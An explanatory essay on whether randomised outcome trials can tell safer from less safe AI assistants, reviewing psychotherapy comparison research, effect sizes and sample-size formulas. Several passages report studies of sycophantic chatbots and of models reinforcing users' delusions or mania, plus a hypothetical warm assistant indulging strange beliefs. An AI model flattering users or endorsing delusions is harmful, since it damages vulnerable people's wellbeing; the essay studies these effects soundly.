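# Whether outcome trials can distinguish safer from less safe AI assistants

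## The question and the argument from psychotherapy

An outcome trial assigns people at random to different treatments or products and compares what later happens to them. Doctors rely on such trials to choose between drugs, and psychotherapy researchers have used them for decades to compare talking treatments. Researchers have recently begun to run them on AI assistants. These are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, tested as users encounter them, with their system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), memory and safeguards. The open question is whether such a trial could show that one assistant leaves its users better off than another, or harms fewer of them.

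Suppose a company announces that its new model is better aligned than the old one and therefore better for the people who use it. "Better aligned" means that the model's behavior is closer to what its makers intend and what users need. The company can test whether the model is better aligned by reading its responses. Whether it is better for users is a claim about their lives, so testing it requires a study that follows them.

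### What the trial would involve

The researchers first recruit users. If they recruit from the general public, they will learn about ordinary users but rather little about people in crisis. Each participant fills in questionnaires on mood and well-being, and a computer then randomly assigns them to assistant A, the old model, or assistant B, the new one. Participants use their assistant for some weeks, ideally without knowing which version they have, and fill in the same questionnaires again. The researchers compare the two groups' average scores, usually after adjusting for each participant's starting score. They should count all participants in their assigned groups, including those who stopped using the assistant early, because people who give up on one assistant may differ from those who give up on the other.

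Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 adults to match the UK census and assigned each to one of five versions of a single open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers made the versions by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity at different strengths, so that they ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Because all five versions came from one model, a difference between the groups would point to the altered trait. A trial comparing two companies' products would be harder to interpret because the products differ in many ways.

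Without random assignment, it is difficult to establish cause, as *Living with AI Companions* (2026) shows. The study surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and followed up about a year later. According to its title, sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being through less contact with other people. But these users had chosen how much to use the service, and people who are already losing touch with friends may turn to a chatbot for that reason. Only 439 of the users (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, but the correction depends on assumptions about why they left. Random assignment prevents self-selection at the start, but losing most of the participants is just as serious a problem in a randomized trial.

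### The scales and the size of a difference

Researchers mostly measure outcomes with short questionnaires that psychiatrists and psychologists already use. Four of them come up repeatedly.

| Scale | What people rate | Range | Better scores are |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | How often nine symptoms of depression troubled them in the past two weeks | 0 to 27 | Lower |
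| GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) | How often seven symptoms of anxiety troubled them in the past two weeks | 0 to 21 | Lower |
| WHO-5 (World Health Organization well-being index) | How often they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life in the past two weeks | 0 to 100 | Higher |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they feel isolated or short of company, over 20 items | 20 to 80 | Lower |

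Clinicians commonly use a score of 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 as the threshold for assessing a patient for a disorder. Large online trials often use abbreviated scales. Kirk and colleagues used a four-item measure of depression and anxiety and an eight-item version of the loneliness scale, together with the WHO-5. These scales all predate current chatbots, so none of them measures attachment to a chatbot, and some trials add their own measures. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

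A point on the PHQ-9 and a point on the WHO-5 are different things, so researchers convert differences to a common unit. The standardised mean difference, written *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the measure, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. (A close relative, *g*, includes a small correction for small samples.) Say that after eight weeks the users of assistant B average 7 on the PHQ-9, the users of assistant A average 8, and the SD is 5. Then:

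*d* = (8 − 7) / 5 = 0.2

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a *d* of 0.2, the two groups' scores overlap almost entirely. A randomly chosen user of B would have a better score than a randomly chosen user of A about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. This difference is nearly negligible for a single user but can matter across a population. If scores followed a bell curve, about 34% of A's users and 27% of B's would score above 10, a difference of about 70,000 people per million.

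Real trials of assistants have found differences of this size. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had US adults discuss personal matters for three weeks with differently instructed versions of an AI. One version was sycophantic, meaning that it affirmed users' views and reasoning, and another was neutral. Afterwards, users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, and users of the neutral version rated theirs at 5.70. The difference is 0.19 points and the reported *d* is 0.20, which implies an SD of just under one point. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result is tentative.

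### Two senses of "safer"

An assistant is safer in behaviour if it gives fewer harmful, flattering or misleading responses in tests, and safer in outcome if it leaves users better off or harms fewer of them. Nearly all the evidence companies publish about users' welfare is about behaviour.

The nearest real case to the imagined announcement is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that responses falling short of its own standards became 65% to 80% less frequent across several areas of mental health after an update to GPT-5. Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of verdicts. These are large improvements in what the model writes, but OpenAI gave no figures on how the people in those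 conversations fared afterwards.

Later work has broadened the behavioural evidence. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 simulated users, written to represent suicidal thinking, psychosis and mania. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, against 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a public test for grading responses, which the company built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The "user wellbeing" results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also come from tests of the model before its release. Transluce pointed out that simulation lets researchers put the same user in front of every model without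 exposing a real person in crisis to a bad response. It is also reasonable to expect that an assistant that stops endorsing delusions will do less damage, but graded responses don't measure how much less, or to how many people.

"Safer in outcome" can refer to a small shift in the average across all users or to rare, severe harm to a few, and these two measures can favor different assistants. In a hypothetical case, two assistants have a million users each. Assistant A is warm and encouraging, and its users average one point higher on the 100-point WHO-5 than the users of assistant B, which is drier and readier to disagree. Assistant A also goes along with strange beliefs more often, and thirty of its users suffer a psychotic episode that they would not otherwise have had, compared with ten of B's. A is therefore safer when judged by the average, but B is safer when judged by severe harm.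 The average would barely reflect that harm, because even if each of the 20 additional people falls by 60 points on the WHO-5, the mean for A's million users drops by only about 0.001 of a point. Clinicians grading transcripts would probably prefer B, and they would be right about the psychotic episodes but wrong about the average. How to weigh a slight gain for a million people against 20 psychotic episodes is a moral question that more data cannot settle.

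The trials already show a milder version of this split. Kirk and colleagues found that average emotional health after four weeks was the same for people who used warm and cold versions of their model. Yet some participants grew sadder each week at the end of their conversations while enjoying the assistant less, which the researchers read as a sign of dependency. They estimated one additional case for every 23 people who had a warm version. That estimate rests on a one-sided test and the researchers' own classification, and the pattern is neither rare nor severe. It does show that some people can change while the average stays the same. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked separately, from the outset, whether a group's average well-being changed and whether more individuals deteriorated. They defined deterioration as crossing a clinical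 threshold or worsening by more than measurement error could explain.

Severe cases are rare. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a trial with 2,000 participants, that would be about three people a week. Most of them would be in that state whichever assistant they used.

### The sceptical argument

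Psychotherapy researchers have compared treatments to find out which work better, and have mostly found small differences or none. Their experience suggests an argument against expecting much from trials of assistants. The version given here is a reconstruction and does not come from any single critic.

1. Competently made assistants differ little in their average effect on users.
2. Trials of ordinary size cannot detect small differences.
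3. The differences that do appear follow the researchers' preferences.
4. So outcome trials cannot support a claim that one model's alignment improves welfare.

Each premise has a counterpart in psychotherapy research. The first resembles the Dodo bird verdict, the claim that all genuine psychotherapies work about equally well. The second concerns statistical power, the probability that a trial finds a difference of a given size if that difference exists. The third concerns researcher allegiance, an investigator's belief in, or stake in, one of the treatments. Together, the premises make it hard for an advocate of the new model to support their case with a trial. The first two give reason to expect that a trial will find no difference, and the third gives reason to discount any difference it does find.

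The word "competently" is a weak point in the argument. If an assistant plainly does harm, a sceptic can reply that its makers were not competent, and if that reply is always available, no result could count against the first premise. The premise therefore needs a standard of competence that people can apply before the outcomes are known, such as a passing score on tests of behaviour. It also covers only averages, so someone who claims that the new model prevents a few dozen suicides can accept it. The second premise is then a bigger problem for that claim, because rare events require far larger trials.

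The argument also depends on what "cannot" means in the conclusion. It might mean that trials cannot do this in practice, given researchers' money, time and access, or that they cannot do it in principle, however large and careful they are. The second and third premises support only the practical reading. By September 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI. A company that randomly assigned a tiny fraction of such users would have a larger sample than any psychotherapy researcher has ever had, and teams with no stake in the result could run the analysis.

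The first premise doesn't support the stronger reading either. If two assistants have the same average effect, a big enough trial can show that any difference is too small to matter, which would be evidence against the company's claim. Kirk and colleagues came close to such a result. Their estimate for emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so any average effect in the general public over four weeks was probably tiny.

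The four premises leave out a separate objection that does hold in principle. A new release usually changes tone, speed, memory and safeguards along with whatever its makers call alignment. A perfect trial of the old product against the new could therefore show that users did better with the new one without showing that alignment was the reason.

### How far the comparison with psychotherapy holds

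Psychotherapy is a fair model for this problem because in both cases the treatment is talk, and researchers learn how people are doing mainly by asking them. Someone who has come to like a therapist or a chatbot may give more positive answers for that reason alone. The uses also overlap. A third of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose products. Some researchers already treat chatbots as a form of therapy. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* (2025), an opinion article, points to a growing number of randomised trials in which chatbot therapy proved effective. Those trials mostly test whether a chatbot helps at all, which is easier to show than whether one chatbot helps more than another.

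AI assistants also differ from therapists in several ways that make them easier to study. No two therapists deliver a treatment in the same way, and a therapist cannot change one habit while keeping everything else the same. Engineers can copy a model exactly, change one thing about it and give each version to millions of people. Ibrahim and colleagues used written instructions to change the AI's behaviour, keeping those on tone and format identical and varying only how the AI responded to a participant's views.

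Other differences make trials of assistants harder than trials of therapy. People usually enter therapy because something is wrong, so they have room to improve, whereas most users of a general assistant are not ill and may want help with a spreadsheet. A school of therapy also stays available for decades while researchers study it. But when Transluce tested GPT-4o and other models of its generation in 2026, the companies had withdrawn them from their consumer apps, and the researchers could reach them only through the developer API.

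## Why comparisons of psychotherapies rarely find a difference

The idea that rival talking therapies work about equally well is older than the trials that test it. In 1936 the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig observed that therapists of very different schools could all point to successes, and he argued that these came mainly from what the schools had in common. The idea is now called the Dodo bird verdict, after a scene he borrowed from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in which the animals run a race, nobody measures how far anyone has run, and the Dodo declares that everybody has won and all must have prizes.

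### From Eysenck to the first meta-analysis

The trials came about because Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, argued in 1952 that the available figures did not support the idea that psychotherapy helps people recover. He had gathered reports on patients with what doctors then called neuroses and compared their progress with estimates of recovery without psychotherapy. By his count, 44% of patients in psychoanalysis improved, against 64% of those in mixed forms of therapy and 72% of those who had only custodial care or treatment from a general practitioner. The comparison was weak because nobody had assigned the patients at random and different doctors had judged improvement by different standards. Eysenck was also not neutral. *Is psychotherapy effective?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2018) points out that he exempted behaviour therapy from his criticism because he considered it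 scientific and effective.

Other researchers responded with controlled trials, and by 1975 there were enough for Lester Luborsky, Barton Singer and Lise Luborsky to count how often one therapy beat another and how often the two tied. Ties were the usual result, and the title of their paper quoted the Dodo. Counting this way is flawed because a trial too small to detect a real difference counts as a tie.

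In 1977, Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass averaged the results of trials instead of counting them. They converted each result to a standardised mean difference and pooled about 400 controlled trials with some 50,000 patients, a method called meta-analysis. The average treated patient did 0.68 SD better than the average control, and so better than 75% of untreated patients. Smith and Glass also compared types of therapy and found little difference between them after allowing for other differences among the trials. Their analysis therefore contradicted Eysenck's doubts that therapy works, but supported Rosenzweig's view that the type of therapy matters little.

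The best-known single trial came from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Irene Elkin and colleagues, who reported the results in 1989, randomly assigned 250 depressed outpatients to one of four 16-week treatments. Some patients received cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which they learned to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and others received interpersonal therapy, which focuses on the patient's current relationships. The rest took either the antidepressant imipramine or a placebo pill, and had regular supportive meetings with a doctor. All four groups improved. The researchers found no evidence that either psychotherapy was better than the other, and few significant differences in average scores among the four treatments, including the placebo.

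### Pooling the head-to-head trials

Chance can strongly affect the result of a trial with about 60 patients per group, so researchers pooled trials that had compared therapies directly. In 1997 the American psychologist Bruce Wampold and his colleagues collected nearly 300 such comparisons from six journals. They included only "bona fide" therapies, meaning treatments that therapists seriously intended to work, and excluded sham sessions used as controls. They examined the spread of the differences rather than the average, because the sign of each difference depends on an arbitrary choice of which therapy to subtract from the other. If some therapies are better than others, large differences should appear more often than chance would produce. *In pursuit of truth* (Wampold, Flückiger and colleagues, 2016) reports that the differences in the 1997 analysis clustered around zero, as they would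 if no therapy were better than any other.

The 1997 team also estimated an upper limit on the typical difference between therapies. They averaged the differences, ignoring their signs, and got about 0.20 SD. This is too high, because chance alone makes any two groups differ a little, and without their signs these differences can't cancel out. In 2014, Marcus and colleagues estimated the effect of chance using newer trials from the same journals. They made the same calculation on patients' scores from before treatment, when randomly assigned groups differ only by chance, and got 0.11. After treatment, the figure was 0.29 for the symptoms that the therapies targeted, which leaves roughly 0.18 for real differences. Unlike the 1997 team, they could reject the hypothesis that all the therapies were equally effective for those symptoms, but they could not reject it for other measures.

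More trials have tested psychotherapy for depression than for any other disorder. In 2008, Pim Cuijpers pooled 53 head-to-head comparisons. Interpersonal therapy was about 0.2 SD more effective than the alternatives, and supportive counselling, which offers a sympathetic listener but no particular technique, was slightly less effective. CBT and the other types did not differ significantly from the rest. Braun, Gregor and Tran (2013), in *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches*, found similar results in 53 trials with 3,965 patients. Supportive therapy did worse on some measures at the end of treatment, but there were no significant differences at follow-up.

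Many pairs of therapies have been compared directly in only a few trials or in none. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* (Barth, Munder and colleagues, 2013) therefore used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. If therapy A beats a waitlist by 0.8 SD in some trials and therapy B beats one by 0.7 SD in others, A should beat B by about 0.1 SD, provided the two sets of trials are otherwise alike. Across 198 trials with 15,118 patients, the estimated differences between the seven therapies ranged from 0.01 to 0.30 SD. Of the 21 differences, only the advantage of interpersonal therapy over supportive counselling was statistically significant.

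More trials have not revealed more differences between therapies. By 2022 the Amsterdam database held 878 trials, according to *Psychological treatment of depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2023). The group's largest network meta-analysis covered 331 trials of eight therapies, and again only supportive counselling did worse than the others. Even that difference may be an artefact, because researchers often use counselling as the control for a therapy they are more interested in, and the counselling patients may then get a poor version of it.

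### How the comparison group shapes the result

Differences between therapies look tiny beside the effects Smith and Glass reported, but the two measure different things. Barth and colleagues' network meta-analysis lets us see the effect of one treatment, CBT for depression, against several comparison groups.

| CBT compared with | Lead of CBT, in SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.91 |
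| Usual care | 0.45 | 0.32 to 0.58 |
| Placebo | 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.61 |
| Supportive counselling | 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.33 |
| Psychodynamic therapy | 0.06 | −0.22 to 0.33 |
| Problem-solving therapy | 0.04 | −0.17 to 0.25 |
| Interpersonal therapy | −0.14 | −0.33 to 0.07 |

The measured effect of CBT can be large, moderate or negligible, depending on what the control group receives. A trial measures the difference between two groups, so the effects of anything both groups receive cancel out. In depression trials, people on a waitlist improve by about 0.40 SD while they wait, according to Munder and colleagues, and comparing therapy with a waitlist subtracts that improvement. The result still includes the effects of everything else that waiting patients lack, such as a regular hour with an attentive person and the hope that comes from being in treatment. If the control group receives another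 credible therapy, those effects cancel too, leaving little except the difference in technique.

"Usual care" is a looser category, which means very little treatment for some patients and antidepressants or even psychotherapy for others. Munder and colleagues cite a trial in which the usual-care group had both, in line with Dutch treatment guidelines. An effect of 0.3 SD over that kind of care would be more impressive than the same effect over an occasional visit to a general practitioner.

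For the same reason, ranking therapies by how far each one beats its own control groups is risky. In the 2023 overview by Cuijpers and colleagues, life-review therapy, in which mostly older patients look back over their lives, beats control groups by 1.10 SD. Behavioural activation, which gets patients doing rewarding things again, beats them by 1.05, CBT by 0.73 and psychodynamic therapy by 0.39. But these figures come from different trials with different patients and controls, and almost all the differences between therapies lose significance when researchers analyse the whole network of trials together. Even within CBT, trials of the manual by Aaron Beck, who founded the approach, average 0.95 SD, while trials of a course called Coping with Depression average 0.38.

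### Was Eysenck right after all?

The choice of comparison group is also central to a recent dispute over whether therapy works as well as Smith and Glass thought. In *Was Eysenck right after all?*, Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2018) began with 369 comparisons between a therapy for depression and a control group. The average effect was 0.70 SD, almost exactly the figure from 1977, but it ranged from 1.11 SD in trials with the highest risk of bias to 0.46 SD in those with the lowest. When the researchers dropped trials that used a waitlist, kept only Western trials with a low risk of bias, and adjusted for studies that had probably gone unpublished, the effect in Western trials fell from 0.63 to 0.31 SD. That is a little above 0.24 SD, their own estimate of the smallest effect that matters to a depressed patient. They concluded that Eysenck was "probably wrong" but that biases they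 could not measure left some doubt.

They object to waitlists because people who know treatment is coming may stop trying to help themselves. The control group would then do worse than it would have done without the trial, making the therapy look better than it is. Munder and colleagues disagreed and reanalysed the same data. They argued that a waitlist is the closest ethical substitute for no treatment when testing Eysenck's claim that therapy is no better than no treatment. They also questioned the evidence that waitlists do harm, which came from an indirect comparison. The waitlist trials had recruited people seeking treatment, while the trials with an untreated group had recruited students or members of the public through screening. In trials of psychotherapy proper for adults with diagnosed depression, they found an effect of 0.75 SD against a waitlist, 0.31 against usual care and 0.43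 against other controls.

The two teams agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both estimate a benefit of about 0.3 SD over ordinary care, and much of their disagreement is about which question to ask. The comparison with a waitlist matters to a patient who can get no other help, but not to a health service deciding whether to add therapy to existing care. However, Munder and colleagues did not account for trial quality, which weakens their defence of the higher figure. Even with waitlist trials included, the effect falls to about 0.50 SD when the analysis is restricted to trials at low risk of bias and adjusted for unpublished ones. Other analyses also find smaller effects in better trials. In *The effects of psychotherapy for adult depression are overestimated*, the 11 trials that met all eight quality criteria averaged 0.22 SD, against 0.74 for the rest. *Does the use of pharmacotherapy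 interact with the effects of psychotherapy?* (2023) reports an effect of 0.71 SD overall and 0.45 in trials at low risk of bias.

Eysenck was therefore very probably wrong that therapy does nothing, but Smith and Glass very probably overestimated its effect. The lower estimates also make it less surprising that trials rarely find differences between therapies. If a typical therapy improves on ordinary care by only 0.3 SD, two competent therapies are unlikely to differ by more than that.

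### Are the therapies equal because of what they share?

Researchers have offered three explanations for why trials rarely find a difference between psychotherapies. The therapies may be equally effective because they share the ingredients that help patients. They may differ by amounts that the trials were too small to detect. Or each may suit some patients better than others, so that the differences cancel out in the average.

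Wampold is the best-known defender of the view that psychotherapies work mostly through ingredients they share, called "common factors". These include a trusting relationship with the therapist (the "alliance"), the therapist's empathy, and a plan that the patient believes in. Wampold and colleagues estimate the effects of factors such as alliance and empathy at 0.50 to 0.75 SD, compared with about 0.20 SD for the difference between one treatment and another.

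These two figures are less comparable than they look, because researchers can assign patients to treatments at random but can hardly assign them to a good or a bad relationship with their therapist. Patients who are already recovering may warm to their therapist as a result, which would link alliance to outcome even if the alliance had no effect. Equal averages also do not show that two treatments work in the same way, since two drugs can lower blood pressure by the same amount through different mechanisms. Trials that remove one ingredient of a treatment at a time test the theory more directly.

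Supportive counselling should also be a good test of common-factor theory, because it consists of little besides common factors. If those were sufficient, it should do as well as CBT, but several meta-analyses have found it somewhat weaker. Defenders of the theory reply that trials often include a poor version of counselling. Wampold and colleagues also argue that patients need to feel they are acting on their particular problem, so the theory itself predicts that a therapy without structure will do worse. This second reply is consistent with their theory, but it makes "a structured plan aimed at the problem" a common factor, so the theory now includes part of what advocates of specific techniques were claiming.

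### Were the trials too small?

In 1989, Alan Kazdin and Debra Bass reviewed the statistical power of therapy trials and found that most were large enough to detect the big benefit of therapy over no treatment, but too small to detect a difference between two therapies. Small trials remained common, and the median group in the 198 trials that Barth and colleagues pooled had 23 patients. Only 130 of the 878 trials in the Amsterdam database compare two psychotherapies with each other. Cuijpers warned in 2016 that comparative trials of depression treatment lacked the power to settle whether the therapies are equally effective.

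The intervals in the table leave much uncertain. CBT leads psychodynamic therapy by 0.06 SD, but the data are compatible with anything from a deficit of 0.22 to a lead of 0.33. The top of that range is above the 0.24 SD that Cuijpers's group regards as meaningful to patients. When Barth and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the larger trials, those with at least 50 patients per group, the lead of interpersonal therapy over supportive counselling grew from 0.30 to 0.45 SD but was no longer statistically significant, because so few trials were left.

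The same mistake can make a treatment look harmless. In 2002 Foa and colleagues studied whether "prolonged exposure", in which trauma survivors confront their memories, temporarily makes symptoms worse. In their trial, one group of assault victims began exposure in the third session and another in the fourth, and the researchers compared how many in each group deteriorated between those sessions. More people deteriorated in the group that had started exposure, but most of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers called the results reassuring. Wampold and colleagues converted the differences to standard units and got an average of 0.44 SD. They observed that advocates of CBT treat an advantage of about 0.20 SD as proof of superiority, so the field can't also dismiss a difference of 0.44 SD in the direction of harm. Foa's data do not establish that exposure harms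 people, because a difference of that size could be due to chance in a small sample, but they are a poor basis for reassurance.

Small sample sizes explain why single trials so often find no difference, but they explain the pooled results of hundreds of trials less well. The pooled results make it very unlikely that CBT differs from the other well-studied depression therapies by as much as half a standard deviation (SD). They have not ruled out differences of 0.1 to 0.2 SD, the range where most of the serious estimates fall.

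### Do the differences cancel?

Suppose that half of all patients do 0.3 SD better with therapy A and the other half do 0.3 SD better with therapy B. The average outcomes will then be identical however many patients take part, even though the choice of therapy matters to every patient. The range of scores in each group may not reveal the pattern either, since both groups contain the same mixture of well-matched and badly matched patients. To find it, researchers have to guess which characteristic determines who benefits from which therapy, and measure it before treatment begins.

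Project MATCH, an American study of alcohol treatment that reported its main results in 1997, remains one of the most thorough attempts to match patients to therapies. The researchers randomly assigned 1,726 people to CBT, to a short therapy designed to strengthen their motivation, or to sessions that introduced them to the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous, and followed everyone for a year. They had predicted which kinds of drinker would do better with which treatment, but only one of the ten characteristics in their main predictions clearly mattered. Outpatients with few psychiatric problems had more sober days after the twelve-step sessions than after CBT.

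The evidence for depression is thinner. Elkin and colleagues found clear differences among their four treatments only in the more severely depressed patients, but the main contrast there was between imipramine and the placebo. Barth and colleagues found that therapy worked about equally well in the general population of depressed adults and in special groups such as older people and new mothers. However, their test compares whole trials and could easily miss differences among the patients within each trial. Some matching effects probably exist, but the results make it unlikely that large ones are common and depend on the obvious characteristics that researchers have measured.

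### The case for cognitive behavioural therapy

Three meta-analyses published in 2014 concluded, with caveats, that CBT is better than its rivals, either in general or for anxiety. Tolin compared CBT with other therapies for anxiety disorders. Marcus and colleagues, who had measured the role of chance, found that CBT led by 0.16 SD on targeted symptoms and by 0.07 SD on other outcomes. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues reported much larger gaps in a network meta-analysis of treatments for social anxiety. Compared with a waitlist, individual CBT was better by 1.19 SD and psychodynamic therapy by 0.62 SD. The estimated lead of CBT over psychodynamic therapy was 0.56 SD, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.00. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had already recommended individual CBT as the treatment of choice for social anxiety.

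Wampold and colleagues replied to these three analyses in a 2016 article. Tolin's result had fallen to a non-significant 0.14 SD after he corrected an error that had inflated one trial's effect tenfold. Wampold and colleagues considered this and the 0.16 SD in Marcus's analysis too small to matter. They added that none of the three analyses had found an advantage on anything except the targeted symptoms. Over 90% of people with social phobia also qualify for another diagnosis, so a lower score on one symptom scale may be a surrogate endpoint, an easy measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, as when a trial measures blood pressure instead of heart attacks.

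Wampold and colleagues also argued that CBT is not a consistent category. Tolin counted a therapy as CBT if it contained any of a long list of elements, such as relaxation training or exposure to feared situations. Mayo-Wilson's team put exposure and social skills training in a separate class. Wampold's group examined nine direct comparisons between versions of CBT in that team's data and found that the versions differed by more than chance would explain.

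Their most damaging criticism concerns individual trials. In one trial of treatment for social phobia, the CBT patients received 20 hours of contact plus homework, while the "supportive therapy" patients received 3 hours with therapists who were not allowed to give advice. In another, the comparison group had to face feared situations before they had learned to relax, and were told not to use the relaxation skills they were still learning. The developer of the therapy that did better led that trial and supervised its therapists. In a network meta-analysis, a large advantage for CBT over a weak version of one therapy also raises its estimated advantage over therapies that were never in the trial.

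Part of the reply is less convincing. Wampold and colleagues looked hardest at trials with large results in favour of CBT, but flaws in a trial can hide a difference as easily as create one. They also ran an overall test of whether the seven classes of treatment for social anxiety were equal, and could not reject that hypothesis (p = 0.19). An overall test can miss one real difference among many small ones. This test also treats the differences between the 21 possible pairs of treatments as separate pieces of evidence, although six of them determine the other 15.

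It therefore remains plausible that CBT has an advantage in social anxiety, although the size of the published estimate is partly due to weak comparison groups. Differences between therapies are most credible when only one treatment targets a specific symptom and the trial measures that symptom. Marcus and colleagues found that the trials with the largest differences in their data compared a focused treatment for tics, panic attacks or social phobia with something less specific, such as meditation or supportive therapy. They thought it would be irresponsible to withhold a proven treatment from someone seeking relief from panic attacks, but they doubted that the choice of treatment manual makes much difference to most patients.

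### What carries over to assistants

If assistants resemble therapies in this respect, the sceptic is probably right that they differ little on average. The research on therapy also suggests that a difference is most likely to appear in the specific problem a treatment targets. A trial of an assistant trained to stop encouraging emotional dependence should therefore measure emotional dependence as well as general well-being, and should include people who are prone to it. Wampold and colleagues want trials to measure both the targeted problem and general well-being, because improvement in the first may not make people's lives better.

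Choosing between two assistants requires a trial that includes both, not separate trials that compare each with a waitlist. If one company finds that its product beats a waitlist by 0.6 SD and another finds 0.3, the gap may come from the people they recruited or from what the control groups did while they waited.

When such a trial finds no significant difference, the assistants may be nearly equal, or the trial may have been too small to tell. Only the interval around the estimate can show which. Suppose researchers decide beforehand that any difference under 0.10 SD is too small to matter. Decades of depression trials do not show that CBT and psychodynamic therapy are equal by that standard, because the interval runs from −0.22 to 0.33. The trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues does meet the standard for average emotional health, because its much narrower interval lies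 within 0.10 SD of zero. Wampold and colleagues recommend testing psychotherapies this way. Before seeing any results, researchers set a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. They then claim that a treatment is no worse than its rival only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin.

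## How many users a comparison needs

Whether an interval fits inside such a margin depends mostly on how many people take part. Researchers can calculate how many they need before recruiting anyone, once they decide how small a difference they want to detect.

### The formula

If a trial compares two assistants with *n* people in each group, the groups' averages will differ by chance even if the assistants have identical effects. The standard error is the typical size of this chance difference. It is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, or 0.2 with 50 people per group and 0.02 with 5,000.

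By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large, in either direction, in no more than 5% of trials. The observed difference then has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all trials would still miss the threshold, since the observed difference falls below the true one as often as above it. For 80% of trials to pass, the usual target for statistical power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all:

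*d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*)

Rearranging gives the number of people each group needs:

*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Because the formula squares the difference, halving *d* quadruples the number of people needed. *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, lists the constants for stricter choices. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, which raises the 15.7 to 21.0.

| True difference (*d*) | On the PHQ-9, if the SD is 5 | People per group | Recruits per group if 20% drop out |
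|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 63 | 79 |
| 0.2 | 1 point | 393 | 491 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 points | 1,570 | 1,963 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 points | 6,280 | 7,850 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 points | about 39,000 | about 49,000 |

The last column allows for people who leave before the final questionnaire. If 20% leave, researchers must recruit 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as many. Recruiting more people makes up for the smaller sample but does not remove the bias from uneven dropout.

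Pim Cuijpers arrived at the same figure, 491 patients per group, in a 2015 article on therapies for depression. Recent meta-analyses had put the difference between those treatments at about 0.2 SD. According to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, he pointed out that no trial of psychotherapy for depression had been that large.

A trial with 393 people per group is large enough to detect a difference of 0.2 SD, but too small to measure it precisely. The 95% interval extends about 0.14 SD either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.2 would be compatible with anything from 0.06 to 0.34. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, recommend choosing the width of the interval first when the aim is to learn how large an effect is. By their formula, an interval extending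 0.05 SD either side of the estimate requires about 3,070 people per group.

Testing several outcomes increases the number of users a trial needs. If a trial uses five scales and the researchers want to keep the overall risk of a chance finding near 5%, they can require significance at the 1% level on each scale. They then need about 50% more users.

### How large the trials have been

Flint, Cuijpers and colleagues (2014), in *Is there an excess of significant findings in published studies of psychotherapy for depression?*, examined 212 comparisons between a therapy and a control group. The median comparison had 22 treated patients and 21 controls. They calculated that if the true effect was the pooled estimate of 0.55 SD, average power was 49%, so about 104 of the comparisons should have been significant. In fact, 123 (58%) were.

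The surplus suggests that some disappointing results went unpublished or were presented as positive. It is only borderline significant (p = 0.051) when the team counts whole studies instead of comparisons, so the evidence is not overwhelming. The surplus also depends on the assumed effect of 0.55 SD. If therapy works better than that, the trials had more power and the surplus is smaller. Flint and colleagues think 0.55 is more likely to be too high than too low, because missing failures would have inflated it.

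Trials comparing therapy with a control group have an average power of 49%, and that comparison is easier than one between two therapies. With 22 patients per group and a true difference of 0.2 SD between two therapies, power is only about 10%. If the two therapies were identical, 5% of trials would still produce a significant result.

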